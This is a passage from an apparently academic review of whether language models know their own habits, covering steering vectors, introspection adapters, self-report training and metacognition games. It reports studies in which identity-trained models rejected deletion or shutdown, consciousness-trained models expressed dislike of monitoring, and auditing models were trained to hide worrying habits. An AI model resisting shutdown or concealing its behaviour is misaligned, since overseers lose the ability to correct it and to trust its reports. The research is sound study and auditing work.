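Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) provide the clearest test of this last point in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*. They fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-4.1 on wrong answers to trivia questions, which can make a model harmful in many unrelated ways, and then on correct answers to reverse the effect. They rated the harmfulness of the models' responses from 0 to 1, counting only the worst of ten responses to each prompt, and asked the models to rate themselves. Average harmfulness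 rose from 0.07 to 0.71 after the wrong answers and fell to 0.43 after the correct ones. The self-ratings rose from 0.04 to 0.62, then fell to 0.14.

So the self-ratings rose and fell with the behaviour, but after the repair they fell much further than the behaviour did. Most of the gap comes from the two smaller models. The full-sized GPT-4.1 returned to a harmfulness of 0.18, while the smaller models still produced harmful responses even though their self-ratings had largely recovered. A shared cause would explain why both measures rose, but it cannot fully explain the effect of the repair, which changed the self-ratings more than the behaviour.

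The objection to calling any of this self-knowledge is that the vector may only make a concept more salient. If training strengthens the network's representation of risk, the network becomes more likely both to choose the risky option and to answer "risk" when asked "risk or safety?" Neither effect requires the network to represent who is taking the risks. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* describes it as unsurprising that a network can name an injected concept, and fine-tuning may add a concept in much the same way, but permanently.

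Wang and colleagues' other tasks support this reading because they were not about the model itself. In one, a model learned the distances and directions from "City 12345" to various real cities and could then identify the city. Here too, adding a single vector wherever the code name appeared could produce the ability. A model's description of its own habit may therefore be an ordinary case of stating what many training examples have in common.

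Narrow fine-tuning makes its subject salient even in unrelated contexts. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared models' activations on the first few tokens of random web pages before and after fine-tuning. For a model trained on risky financial advice, the average difference translated into tokens such as "stocks", "investments" and "high". When the researchers amplified this difference and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the model wrote about tripling the risk and high-growth stocks. Mixing unrelated text into the training data removed most of the effect. Ordinary training data are far more varied than a few thousand gambles, so the habits they produce may leave no such trace for a self-report to draw on.

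We can separate self-knowledge from salience by asking the fine-tuned model about others. If it also describes its user, a stranger and another company's assistant as risk-seeking, the concept of risk has merely become more active. If only its description of itself changes, the network must somehow connect the habit to the speaker. The results with Macbeth and the other shoppers show that networks can, in principle, form such connections. The models had to keep apart 500 weights, some positive and some negative, so a general increase in the salience of ceilings could not have produced the correct reports. But the models connected the preferences to named characters, and a connection to "Macbeth" doesn't represent the model itself any more than a connection to "City 12345" does.

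The remaining condition, that the model can use the information for other tasks, is hard to apply when one vector affects everything. A model with the risk vector might correctly forecast that it will gamble in an unfamiliar lottery, but the vector could be pushing the forecast as directly as it pushes the choice. A use that runs against the habit would be more convincing, such as warning a user that the model's advice leans towards gambles and should be discounted. Salience alone would be a poor explanation for that warning.

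### When the report and the habit come apart

If one representation of risk always drove both choices and self-descriptions, changing it should change both. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, tested this in four open models with 7 or 8 billion weights. They measured behaviour with two games, in which a player decides how much risk to take by turning over cards or pumping up a balloon, and self-reports with two psychological questionnaires. They built steering vectors in nine ways, added each one while the model played the games and while it answered the questionnaires, and counted an effect only if it was well outside the range that random vectors produced.

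Vectors built from descriptions of personality, such as "seeks thrills and adventure", changed self-reports in 31 of 40 tests and behaviour in none. Vectors built from the models' own choices in a game changed behaviour in all 16 tests, with a typical effect about 42 times the spread of the random vectors, but their typical effect on self-reports was within the random range. Increasing the strength of either kind of vector did not make it reliably affect both self-reports and behaviour.

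Only vectors built from instructions for a specific game, such as "Take maximum risks. Flip as many cards as possible", regularly changed both behaviour and self-reports. Only 32 percent of their effect on behaviour remained once the researchers had removed superficial cues, such as a preference for larger quantities. The researchers could make a model report less risk while taking more, or the other way round, by combining a vector that affects behaviour with one that affects self-reports and reversing one. This worked for 69 to 89 percent of such combinations, depending on the model.

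These results seem to contradict those of Wang and colleagues, in which a single vector trained only on choices also changed the self-reports. The training data may explain the difference. Wang and colleagues used many different scenarios, and the easiest way to fit them all may be to strengthen a general concept of risk. A vector from one card game can fit its examples with something narrower, such as a tendency to turn over more cards. The vectors built from choices in one game kept only 7 percent of their effect in the other. If this is right, a habit and its description share a cause only when training acts on a concept that underlies both, so a match between them in one fine-tuned model does not guarantee a match in another.

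### Adapters that make a model describe its habits

Models describe their habits unevenly on their own, so several groups have trained them to do it. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned 4,760 versions of a model, each to keep mentioning a topic, such as basketball, but only after a secret code. They trained one shared adapter on 4,660 of these versions to make any version name its topic when asked. On the remaining 100, without the code in the prompt, the adapter's answers scored 4.76 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 1.21 for asking without the adapter. The adapter also worked with kinds of trigger it had never encountered. But an adapter trained on this task was nearly useless for summarising news that a model had learned.

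In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) scaled up the method. They gave several hundred versions of Llama 3.3 70B a wide range of habits, from mentioning tidal pools in any context to playing down fire risks, and trained a single adapter to make each version describe its own habit. They then attached it to 56 models from AuditBench, a collection of models that each have a worrying habit and have been trained not to admit it. The adapter produced a correct description at least once for 50 of the 56. An AI investigator with the adapter and ten guesses identified the habit 59 percent of the time, compared with 53 percent for the next-best tool.

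The adapter's main weakness is that it tends to make a model report some of the habits the adapter was trained on even when the model has none of them. These false reports are especially common with the original Llama. A report obtained with the adapter therefore needs to be checked before it is treated as a finding.

The Stabilized Adapter for self-Report, or SAR, takes a different approach. Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, train a new adapter for each model they want to examine, using that model's own fine-tuning data:

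1. They record the model's activations on its fine-tuning prompts and on ordinary prompts. The average difference is a vector that stands for the habit.
2. They train an adapter to keep this vector active while the model completes sentences such as "One thing a user might find unusual is that, in some replies, I".
3. A further part of the training keeps the model describing the habit in plain English, because otherwise a model that has learned to switch to French may just answer in French.

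The comparison used eight versions of Qwen3 14B, seven with a hidden habit and one without. A question counted as a hit if at least one of five answers described the target behaviour. The average hit rate was 66 percent for SAR and 39 percent for the introspection adapter. The introspection adapter's results also varied widely, from 100 percent on a model that slips French phrases into English answers to zero on one that switches to French entirely. With the introspection adapter, 59 percent of all answers reported a distinctive habit that the model did not have, compared with 29 percent for SAR. These two figures come from an AI judge, and human raters found a smaller difference between the methods. Even when the habit was right, answers from both methods often included a made-up trigger, such as a greeting in Spanish.

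An introspection adapter reveals knowledge rather than installing it if the information in the answer comes from the model's own weights. The adapter is trained before anyone attaches it to a new model, so it cannot contain that model's habit, and the information must come from the new model's weights. Even a rank-1 adapter at a single layer achieved 69 percent of the full adapter's performance in Qwen3 14B. Shenoy and colleagues conclude that the adapter brings out an ability the model already has.

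An adapter could still have learned to detect something that the model never uses to describe itself. One of the researchers' tests suggests that the adapter partly detects how a model differs from the one used to train the adapter. When a habit was new, the adapter got the model to describe it in 22 to 26 percent of answers. When the model used to train the adapter already had the same habit, the rate was only 8 to 10 percent. Without an adapter, the rate was zero.

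SAR is more open to the objection that it installs the answer, because researchers extract the vector for the habit and train the adapter to keep it active. Kutsyk and Zieliński respond by testing the French-switching model at five points in its training. The fine-tuning data were the same throughout, but the hit rate was at most 8 percent while the model had barely learned the habit, and rose above 50 percent once the model had largely learned it. SAR therefore does more than repeat the training data. But the vector also comes from the model at each point, so the result shows that the vector carries information about the habit, but not whether the model could have found that information on its own.

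In both methods, the network that gives the answer differs slightly from the network that people use. Changing a model so that it can report on its behaviour may also change that behaviour. *Strangers to Themselves* found that this happened when a model was fine-tuned on a record of its own behaviour. An auditor can at least detach an adapter after asking the question, which restores the original model.

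## Reports that change the behaviour they describe

A woman who says she will catch the six o'clock train usually knows this because she has decided to, not because she has studied her own habits. Inference, self-simulation and inner monitoring are all ways of finding out about behaviour that is already settled. Saying what one will do can also help to bring it about. In a language model, this could happen within a conversation or through training.

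### Knowing what one will do by deciding

In *Intention* (1957), Elizabeth Anscombe describes a man who goes round a shop with a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he takes. The list and the detective's record may match word for word. If both have "butter" on them but the man takes margarine, the detective should correct his record, whereas the man's mistake is in what he took, and he can't fix it by changing the list. Anscombe thinks that people's knowledge of their own intentional actions resembles the list. She calls it practical knowledge and, following Aquinas, describes it as "the cause of what it understands".

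Anscombe also held that people have this knowledge without observing themselves. *Understanding “Practical Knowledge”* accepts that practical knowledge is thought that "aims at production", but denies that it must always be independent of observation. This matters for a language model because its earlier statements become part of the conversation text it uses to produce later outputs.

Richard Moran applies a similar idea to beliefs and feelings in *Authority and Estrangement* (2001). He imagines a patient whose analyst convinces her that she feels betrayed by someone. She can accept this on the evidence, as she might accept it about a stranger. But she avows the feeling only if she can reach it by thinking about what the other person did, and so deciding whether he betrayed her. Moran also discusses Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a gambler who has resolved to stop. If the gambler treats his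 resolution only as evidence about himself, he has to wonder whether it will hold. More such evidence will not settle what he will do, because that is still up to him.

Moran thinks that evidence still matters after a person has made a decision. Someone who admits that he never keeps his resolutions about bedtime cannot then announce, without qualification, that he is going to bed at midnight. Deciding gives a person knowledge of what she will do only if she generally does what she decides.

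### Whether a person can predict a choice she is still making

If people know their choices by making them, it may be a mistake to predict a choice while still making it. Spohn (1977), in *Where Luce and Krantz Do Really Generalize Savage's Decision Model*, argues that a model of rational choice should contain no probabilities for the agent's own acts. He admits that people say they are unlikely to wear shorts outdoors next winter, but he takes them to mean that they are unlikely to have an occasion to, such as a very warm day or an offer of 1,000 marks. He thinks such a forecast is inappropriate once the person has to decide whether to put the shorts on.

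*Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* (Levi 2007) defends this view with a bet. Suppose a woman prefers tea to coffee, and someone offers her a ticket that pays 10 dollars if she picks tea. She should be willing to pay anything up to 10 dollars, because she can buy the ticket and then pick tea. If the price she would pay measures how probable she thinks her choice is, she must be certain that she will pick tea. Coffee is then no longer a possibility for her, and she has nothing left to decide. Levi says that assigning probabilities to her options is useless to her while she deliberates, but not that it is contradictory.

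Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, had objected that she would pay 9.99 dollars only for the ticket and the tea together. If she doubts at all that she will pick tea after buying the ticket, she may well refuse to pay that much for the ticket alone. Levi replies that if she has such doubts, she is assuming that the choice is partly out of her control, and is therefore predicting and no longer deliberating.

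Alan Hájek rejects the thesis more broadly in *Deliberation welcomes prediction* (2016) and suggests several uses for the probabilities that Levi calls useless. Vavova writes in *Deliberation and prediction* that he also thinks the thesis conflicts with mainstream epistemology and decision theory. An everyday example gives Hájek some support. If a man who has failed four times to quit smoking is deciding whether to keep cigarettes at home, he has good reason to consider how likely he is to fail again. Levi could answer that the man is deliberating about whether to keep cigarettes at home and only predicting whether he will smoke them.

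Even if Levi and Spohn are right, their view limits only what the person choosing can usefully predict. An outsider with a language model's weights could still calculate how likely each option is, including while the model is writing its chain of thought. But their view suggests that a model asked just before a choice what it will do may make the choice in answering and present it as a forecast.

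### Statements that later outputs follow

In a language model, the simplest counterpart to a commitment is a sentence in the model's context. If the model has written "I will take the sure amount", every later token depends partly on that sentence, but whether the model then takes the sure amount depends on its policy.

Suppose a model chooses a sure 50 dollars over a gamble in 80 percent of conversations, and announces beforehand that it will take the sure amount 80 percent of the time and the gamble 20 percent of the time. If the announcements had no effect on its choices, they would be true 68 percent of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Now suppose the model takes the sure amount 95 percent of the time after announcing it, and gambles 60 percent of the time after announcing the gamble. Its announcements are then true 88 percent of the time (0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.6), even though the model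 has learned nothing more about itself. The announcements have also changed its behaviour, raising the share of conversations in which it takes the sure amount from 80 to 84 percent.

A model can behave noticeably less like itself when given its own description. In *The Quine Test*, Babu, Yamshchikov and Shpilman (2026) asked ten models to describe themselves, then gave each description to a fresh copy of the same model as its system prompt. They compared the copy's choices with the original's on 110 questions, such as whether a headline should use a rounded figure or the exact one. A score of 1 means that both chose each option with the same frequency on every question. Fresh copies scored 0.979 without the description and 0.918 with it, while unrelated models scored about 0.89. Unrelated prose of about the same length had only a modestly smaller effect, so much of the shift may come from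 having any long text in the prompt.

Models can follow a self-description that specifies their preferences. When Babu and colleagues gave models about 150 words of explicit preferences and asked them to describe themselves, the descriptions moved other models' scores towards those preferences by 0.185, compared with 0.198 for the original instructions. The researchers caution that this does not explain why ordinary self-descriptions fail, since the models in this test had the instructions in front of them when they wrote. Ordinary self-descriptions may fail because they leave most of the choices open.

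### The fixed-point problem

Fine-tuning can make a self-description last beyond one conversation, but it changes the weights that also produce the behaviour. After learning to report its earlier behaviour accurately, a model may therefore behave differently.

Suppose that a model gives in to pushback 30 percent of the time, and that its developers train it to report this figure. Let *r* be the rate it learns to report and *b*(*r*) the rate at which it gives in after the training. In this invented case,

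*b*(*r*) = 0.1 + 0.5*r*

Training on a report of 30 percent brings the behaviour down to 25 percent, so the report is now 5 points too high. The developers measure the new rate, return to the original model and train it to report 25 percent. The behaviour moves to 22.5 percent. Each further round halves the error, and after five rounds the report is only about 0.3 points too high. The process settles where the report and the behaviour are equal:

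*r* = 0.1 + 0.5*r*, so *r* = 0.1/0.5 = 0.2

A model trained to report that it gives in 20 percent of the time does give in that often, so 20 percent is a fixed point in the mathematical sense. The report is true of the trained model but not of the original, which gives in 30 percent of the time.

The problem is milder if training on the report has less effect on the behaviour. If *b*(*r*) = 0.26 + 0.1*r*, for example, the behaviour falls only from 30 to 29 percent and settles just below that. *Introspective Coupling* limited the effect by penalising a model for departing from its original behaviour while it learned to explain that behaviour. The behaviour still drifted somewhat, and the explanations tended to follow it. When the old and new behaviour called for different explanations, the model's explanation fitted the new behaviour 79 percent of the time for hints in multiple-choice questions,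 82 percent for moral judgements of people's stories and 63 percent for refusals. Without the penalty, the behaviour drifted further and the explanations fitted the old behaviour better.

### A policy that does the opposite of what it reports

Repeated training may never settle. If *b*(*r*) = 1 − *r*, a report of 30 percent produces a rate of 70 percent, and a report of 70 percent produces a rate of 30 percent. The developers would alternate between these two reports forever, although a report of 50 percent would be true. They could reach 50 percent by moving the report only halfway towards the measured rate. At least one true report exists as long as small changes in the report cause only small changes in behaviour, because a continuous curve that stays between 0 and 1 must meet the line *b* = *r*.

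Under a contrary policy, no report of the choice stays true once the model gives it. Suppose that a system prompt tells a model to name the option it will take, A or B, and then to take the other. If the model follows the instruction, it takes B after naming A and A after naming B, so neither answer can be true. The behaviour is still regular, and an observer who keeps her forecast to herself can predict the choice every time once the model has named an option. The model could also say, "I will take whichever option I do not name," which describes its policy correctly without saying which option it will take.

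*Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) considers the related claim that a free agent's choice will sometimes be unpredictable even to someone with full information about the agent and the situation, and even if the agent does not choose at random. The contrary policy supports only the narrower claim that a forecast fails if the model has it before choosing and acts against it, whether the model or an outsider made the forecast.

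### Training models on records of their own behaviour

In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar measured how much this kind of training changes real models, using yes-or-no questions about attitudes and behaviour in 151 categories. "Yes" expresses the attitude in some questions and "no" does in others, so the difference in how often a model expresses the attitude in the two kinds of question shows how much it leans towards saying yes. Models largely share the attitudes but differ in this leaning, so general knowledge of AI is little help in predicting a model's leaning.

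In the main version of the training, each example showed a model several questions of one kind, and the model had to predict how many of 100 such questions it would answer with "yes". The correct reply was the model's own measured rate, such as 83. In a second version, the model had to predict how many more or fewer "yes" answers it would give than a typical model, with replies such as −17. The table shows how much the first version changed the behaviour, and how well each model's forecasts correlated with its own behaviour on 40 categories left out of the training.

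| Model | Average change in behaviour | Correlation before training | Correlation after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.27 | 0.46 | 0.93 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.12 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.05 | 0.76 | 0.95 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.04 | −0.17 | 0.72 |

The last column compares each trained model's forecasts with its behaviour after training. Gemma's forecasts matched its new behaviour (0.95) and its old behaviour (0.94) about equally well, so it had almost reached a fixed point in one round. Blandfort and Pawar conclude that Llama, whose behaviour changed most, partly describes the model it used to be. Their figures do not clearly support this, since Llama's forecasts had a correlation of only 0.74 with its old behaviour. Qwen fits the description better, with 0.95 for the old behaviour and 0.85 for the new. The researchers ran only one round, so it is unknown whether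 more rounds would lead to a fixed point.

The models' new skill hardly transferred to the evaluations in the main study. On the discrimination evaluation, the correlation between Gemma's forecasts from a description and its behaviour rose by 0.41. But the correlation between other models' average behaviour and Gemma's also rose, by 0.12, because the training had made Gemma more typical. Subtracting this leaves a gain of 0.29 for Gemma, and the same calculation gives 0.07 to 0.14 for the other three models. So a model's self-report can become more accurate partly because its behaviour has moved closer to a generic description.

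The training produced no consistent gain on multiple-choice accuracy or pushback. For pushback, Gemma's correlation fell from −0.11 to −0.34, while DeepSeek's rose from 0.06 to 0.29. The version that asked about differences from a typical model increased Gemma's gain on discrimination to 0.40 but produced no gain for DeepSeek. Training on rates also did not consistently help when the models could see the exact test items.

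### Changing the statement to change the behaviour

Li wants reports to influence behaviour. If training requires a model's behaviour to fit a short description, the behaviour should become more predictable. A user could then change it by changing the description, for instance by telling the model to stop taking gender into account. Li also relays the researcher Sam Marks's objection that training may damage the link between reports and behaviour instead of working through it. She agrees that protecting the link against every kind of training may be impossible.

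Hao and Ho (2026) ran the closest test so far in *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*. They trained five open models on 1,200 short dialogues about what "I" refers to. One version of each model learned that it is its weights and ends when no copy of them exists. Other versions learned to identify with the running process, the model family, the goal or the preferences. Hao and Ho filtered out any dialogue that expressed a preference, an intention or a value judgement.

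They then described a maintainer who wanted to end one of these things without affecting the model's performance, and asked the model to approve or reject the plan. Versions that identified with their weights rejected plans to delete them 45 percentage points more often than the untrained models did. The increase was 52 points for versions that identified with the running process and were asked about ending it, but only 8 points for those that identified with their goal. In 14 of 20 comparisons, the models rejected changes to the other things less often than before, so training had not simply made them resist all changes more. The versions that identified with their weights also accepted being shut down in 74 percent of cases when an identical copy would take over, but in only 18 percent when the replacement was an unrelated model.

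*When AI Says It Feels* (2026) summarises a similar finding. Researchers trained models to claim to be conscious, and the models began to express dislike of monitoring and sadness about shutdown, although the training text contained neither. The effect was largest in GPT-4.1 and smaller in two open models.

These results show that training a model on statements can change more than the statements it makes, but they do not yet show that a model will do what it has learned to say it does. Hao and Ho trained models on claims about identity, then had them choose between options in written scenarios, with no real weights at stake. A more direct test would train a model like Li's medical one only to say that it ignores users' suggestions, then measure how often it follows them. The steering experiments by Kocielnik and colleagues give some reason to doubt that this training would change the model's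 behaviour, because vectors built from descriptions of personality changed what models reported about risk without changing how they played.

### A report as reliable as a promise

If a report is true because the model acts on it, it is reliable or unreliable in the same way as a promise. People judge a promise by whether the person has kept similar ones, especially when that was difficult, and much less by how accurately the person observes herself. For a model, the comparable evidence is how often it does what it said it would do after many more turns of conversation, or when the user pushes it to do something else.

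An announcement made in a conversation affects the model's behaviour only in that conversation. The model in the lottery example takes the sure amount 95 percent of the time after announcing that it will, but 80 percent of the time when nobody asks. A tester who always asks first would find that the model usually does what it announced, but would overestimate how often it takes the sure amount in conversations where nobody asks, which make up most of its use. A self-description learned through fine-tuning can affect those conversations too. But if later training makes the model take more risks, it may still describe itself as cautious, so its developers would have to check again whether the description is accurate.

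## What evidence could tell the accounts apart

Suppose a model says that it is cautious about money, and its choices in lotteries are cautious too. It could have counted its earlier answers, described AI assistants in general, simulated a lottery or detected an internal state. Or one change in training could have produced both the habit and the description. A match between what the model says and what it does fits all five accounts, but they predict different results for the match if a researcher changes the conditions.

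### What each account predicts

The table assumes that a model's reports come from a single source. It also assumes that researchers measure the behaviour in conversations where nobody has asked for a report, so that the report cannot cause the behaviour it describes.

| Test | Inference from outputs | Generic knowledge | Self-simulation | Inner monitoring | Shared cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
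| Train an outsider on the same data: does the model still do better? | No | No | Yes, unless the outsider is a close relative | Yes | Probably not |
| Ask about AI in general instead of "you": do the answers fit the model less well? | Yes | No | Yes, unless it uses itself as the example | Yes | Only if the network ties the habit to "I" |
| Hide the model's outputs: do its reports stay accurate? | No | Yes | Yes, if it simulates silently | Yes, if the state is still present | Yes |
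| Edit the internals but keep the text: does the report change to match? | No | No | Yes, if the edit changes the simulated choice | Yes | Yes, if the edit reaches the shared part |
| Match the edit with an odd input: does the model recognise the edit as an edit? | No | No | No | Only if the monitor registers the source | No |
| Lengthen the behaviour: does accuracy fall? | Not if the record covers long cases | A little | Yes, quickly | Yes | A little |
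| Change the behaviour without training on reports: do the reports follow? | Only once the model sees new outputs | No | Yes | Only if the change leaves a detectable state | Yes, if the change acts on a general concept |
| Disable the report: does the behaviour survive? | Yes | Yes | Depends on the step | Yes | No |

Inference from outputs and generic knowledge both predict a tie between the model and an outsider, because an outsider with the same record can draw the same conclusions. A shared cause also predicts a tie. If examples of risky choices give one model both a habit and a description of it, they should do the same to a second model, which could then describe the first correctly by describing itself. Karvonen and colleagues found a tie for prompt edits. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) also found no consistent advantage for a model explaining its own behaviour,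 and success depended at least as much on the explainer's general ability. These ties count against self-simulation and inner monitoring on those tasks, but they do not distinguish among the other three accounts.

A model asked about AI in general has no reason to consult a record of its own behaviour, but it can still use generic knowledge. Blandfort and Pawar found that asking about AI in general did not make forecasts worse. The shared-cause cell is uncertain because a vector that only makes risk more salient would also lead the model to describe AI in general as risk-seeking. That description would happen to fit the model, though it would be wrong about AI in general.

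Three accounts predict that editing a model's internals will change its report, but they disagree about what the new report should match. Suppose a researcher injects caution into the internals while the model forecasts its choice in a lottery. If the model simulates its choice, the forecast should match what it would choose under the same injection. If it monitors its internal state, it should report the caution, whatever it would choose. If its reports and choices share a cause, the injection should make both cautious choices and general descriptions such as "I am cautious" more likely. In each case the report may be wrong about the model's ordinary behaviour, because the edit applies only while the model answers.

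Success in the odd-input test would strongly favour inner monitoring, because a model that only reads its prompt can recognise a strange prompt but not an edit to its activations. But failure, which is what Singh and colleagues found in their three-option test, fits every account. They also note that some prompts probably produce almost the same activations as an edit does, and even a good monitor could not tell those prompts from the edit.

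Longer behaviour is harder for anyone to predict, so a fall in the network's accuracy about itself counts against an account only if it is larger than an outsider's. Self-simulation predicts a steep fall because errors accumulate from word to word. Under inner monitoring, the present state carries less and less information about later turns, whereas a change in the weights affects every turn.

The last test requires disabling the part of the network that the report depends on. If that part is a separate monitor, disabling it should not change the behaviour. If it is a single representation that the report and the behaviour share, disabling it should damage both. If the network reports by self-simulation, disabling the computation of the choice would also damage both, but disabling the step that reads off the result would damage only the report.

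### Labels that the text does not give away

Many experiments have a model label its own internal states. In a good one, the labels are predictable from the hidden states but not from the input. Singh and colleagues' formula, given earlier, measures both kinds of predictability in bits.

For two equally common labels and a guesser that is right with probability *a* on each, the guesses carry

1 + *a* log₂ *a* + (1 − *a*) log₂(1 − *a*)

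bits about the label. An outsider who reads only the text and gets 90 percent of the labels right has about 0.53 of the one bit there is to have. A model that also gets 90 percent right might be doing exactly what the outsider does. Concept injection avoids this because chance decides which trials contain an injection. The text then carries zero bits, and any success above guessing must depend on the activations.

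The condition is necessary because, if the text gives the label away, a correct label is no evidence that the model used anything else. It is not sufficient, because everything a network does depends on its activations. Suppose a researcher injects sadness into half of a model's runs while it rates films out of ten, and the ratings in those runs drop by three points. The ratings now carry information about the injection that the text does not contain, but rating films in this setup doesn't require the model to represent its own sadness. Singh and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the observer's limited access, since a label defined on the activations looks private only to people who cannot read them.

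Self-simulation and a shared cause can also meet the condition. Meeting it rules out explanations that rely on the text alone, but the other tests are needed to tell the remaining accounts apart.

### An invented diagnosis

This example and its figures are invented. An assistant says that it rarely gives in to pushback, perhaps 10 percent of the time. Its developers measure how often it drops a correct answer in 40 school subjects and find an average of 12 percent, compared with 30 percent for similar assistants. The assistant also forecasts its rate for each subject, and these forecasts correlate with the measured rates at 0.60.

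1. **Hide the outputs.** The developers ask for each forecast in a new conversation and allow only a number as the reply. The correlation is 0.58. The model cannot be relying on earlier answers in the conversation, so inference from outputs drops out.
2. **Ask about AI in general.** These answers have a correlation of 0.15 with the model's behaviour, and other assistants' answers about themselves have one of 0.12. Generic knowledge drops out as the main source.
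3. **Change the behaviour.** The developers fine-tune the model on conversations in which it gives in about history, with no questions about its habits. Its rate in history rises from 8 to 60 percent and its forecast from 10 to 52. Neither changes much in other subjects. A fixed description that the model learned in post-training would not have moved. Inner monitoring also becomes less likely, because the new habit is now part of the network's normal state.
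4. **Lengthen the behaviour.** The user now objects ten times instead of once. The correlation is still 0.55, while a separate model's forecasts lose about as much accuracy. This counts against self-simulation, which would have to run through ten exchanges in one forward pass.
5. **Disable the report.** The developers find a direction in the activations whose removal makes the forecasts the same for every subject. Removing it also raises the model's rate of giving in to 31 percent and erases the differences between subjects. Removing random directions has neither effect, and the model answers ordinary questions as well as before. The behaviour has not survived, so a separate monitor is a poor explanation.

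A shared cause is the best remaining explanation. The second test would have been misleading if the developers had compared only averages, because the flattering bias would lead us to expect a low figure for "you" even from a model with no self-knowledge. But the bias cannot produce a correlation across subjects if it shifts the figures by the same amount in every subject.

The fourth result doesn't rule out self-simulation, because the model might have simulated one exchange and assumed that the other nine would go the same way. The developers could test this by choosing subjects on which the model holds out at first and gives in later. If the model's correlation then fell to 0.10 while the outsider's barely changed, self-simulation would be the leading candidate again. Anyone who can talk to the model can run the tests that hide the outputs and ask about AI in general, but disabling the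 report requires access to the network.

### Tests that need no verbal report

A language model is trained on many examples of people describing their own minds, and it can imitate them. Researchers who study animals cannot ask them to describe their minds, so they set tasks in which an animal does better if it acts on its own uncertainty, such as by skipping a trial. Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, adapted this approach to language models using two games.

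In the Delegate Game, a model sees a hard question and either answers it or passes it to a teammate. It is supposed to maximise the number of questions the team gets right. The prompt first shows it 50 earlier questions and whether the teammate got each one right. Suppose the model and the teammate would each get 60 percent right. The team gets 60 percent if the model delegates at random, and 60 + 0.6 × 40 = 84 percent if it delegates exactly the questions it would get wrong.

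Ackerman had already recorded how each model answered the same questions outside the game. The main measure was the correlation between answering a question correctly outside the game and choosing to answer it in the game, after controlling for visible signs of difficulty, such as the question's topic and length. Many of the 17 models had a positive correlation, but the highest on any of the four question sets was 0.3. For models whose probabilities were available, Ackerman could also use the entropy of the earlier answer, which measures how uncertain the model had been. The highest correlation between this entropy measure and the choice in the game was nearly 0.5.

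Most models therefore seem to have some signal of their own confidence and to use it modestly. They often relied as much or more on visible signs of difficulty, and sometimes mistook easier questions for harder ones. Several models, for example, delegated questions with numerical answers more often, although they were better than average at those. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised the team's score above what its better member would have scored alone, by 5.4 and 8.6 percentage points on two of the question sets. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and the newer ones generally did better.

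The game is a better test than asking models how confident they are. When Ackerman asked them, their ratings depended more on visible signs of difficulty than their choices in the game did, and mostly less on entropy. The game may still allow a shortcut, because the letters of the possible answers compete directly with the letter for delegating. An uncertain model could therefore delegate without any signal about its uncertainty. In a version where the model first outputs only its decision, the effect was smaller but generally remained.

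The Second Chance Game tests whether a model can act on what it would answer. The model sees a question from the earlier test and learns that its answer was wrong, sometimes falsely, but does not see that answer. It then has to choose a different one. A new prompt can change an answer by itself, so Ackerman also told the models that their answer had been lost and asked them to choose again. If *n* is the share of answers that change under this neutral prompt and *g* the share that change in the game, the score is

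(*g* − *n*)/(1 − *n*)

A model that changes 20 percent of its answers under the neutral prompt and 50 percent in the game scores 0.3/0.8, or about 0.38. Even the best models changed their answers only about half as often as they should have.

A model could also raise its score without knowing what it would have said. It could pick at random, but then it would do no better than chance on questions it had really got wrong, and the successful models did better. It could pick implausible options, but then it would avoid its earlier second choice. *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, an earlier report on the game, found that GPT-4o's changed answers matched its second choice 43.5 percent of the time on science questions and 73.1 percent on factual ones, against about 33 percent by chance. It could also add noise, which would raise the entropy of its answers. Only GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1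 had scores that none of these strategies could explain on both multiple-choice question sets.

The model seems to be using self-simulation here, but the game includes no comparison with another model. A model told that *someone's* answer was wrong could work out the answer that seems right and reject it, and this would work equally well for a similar model's answers. To test whether the model uses anything specific to itself, researchers could tell it that another model's answer was wrong and check whether it avoids that answer as often as it avoids its own.

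*In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki et al., 2026) describes a stricter game, based on an experiment in which people learn to change their brain activity by watching a score. A model has to repeat one fixed sentence for 50 turns and raise a score without being told how it is calculated. A classifier calculates the score from the model's activations, for instance from how positive they are. Because the sentence is fixed, the model can't raise the score by writing a more cheerful one.

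A model that can control its activations should make them more positive when the score rewards that and less positive when it rewards the opposite. But activations at a middle layer became more positive under both scores, and also under a random one, for neutral sentences from film reviews. Aoki and colleagues found some significant effects across four models and three sets of sentences, but the effects were small and inconsistent. The classifiers were right only 73 percent of the time on average, so the feedback may have been poor. A model could also detect a state without being able to change it.

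### Why behaviour alone cannot settle the mechanism

A look-up table that stores the correct response to each prompt would pass any finite test, including both of Ackerman's games, even though it has no confidence to act on and no choice to simulate. Passing such a test therefore cannot show how a system produces its responses.

The possibility of memorised answers is a weaker objection to real experiments than it sounds, because researchers can make such answers very unlikely by writing new prompts after training has ended. Nobody could store an entry for every text a model might receive. If a table covered 90 percent of the possible prompts, the chance that it would cover all of 100 prompts drawn at random would be 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000.

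Two networks can give the same output for every possible text and still work differently inside, so no set of prompts could tell them apart. One might make a choice and then read it with a separate monitor, while the other might use the same representation to produce both the choice and the report. Singh and colleagues make a similar point when they say that passing their three-option test would not prove that a model introspects.

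The difference matters once somebody changes the network, though until then it might not matter to someone who only wants accurate reports. Further training could change what the network with the monitor chooses and leave the monitor working, but it might break the link between the report and the choice in the network with a shared representation.

### What interventions and circuits add

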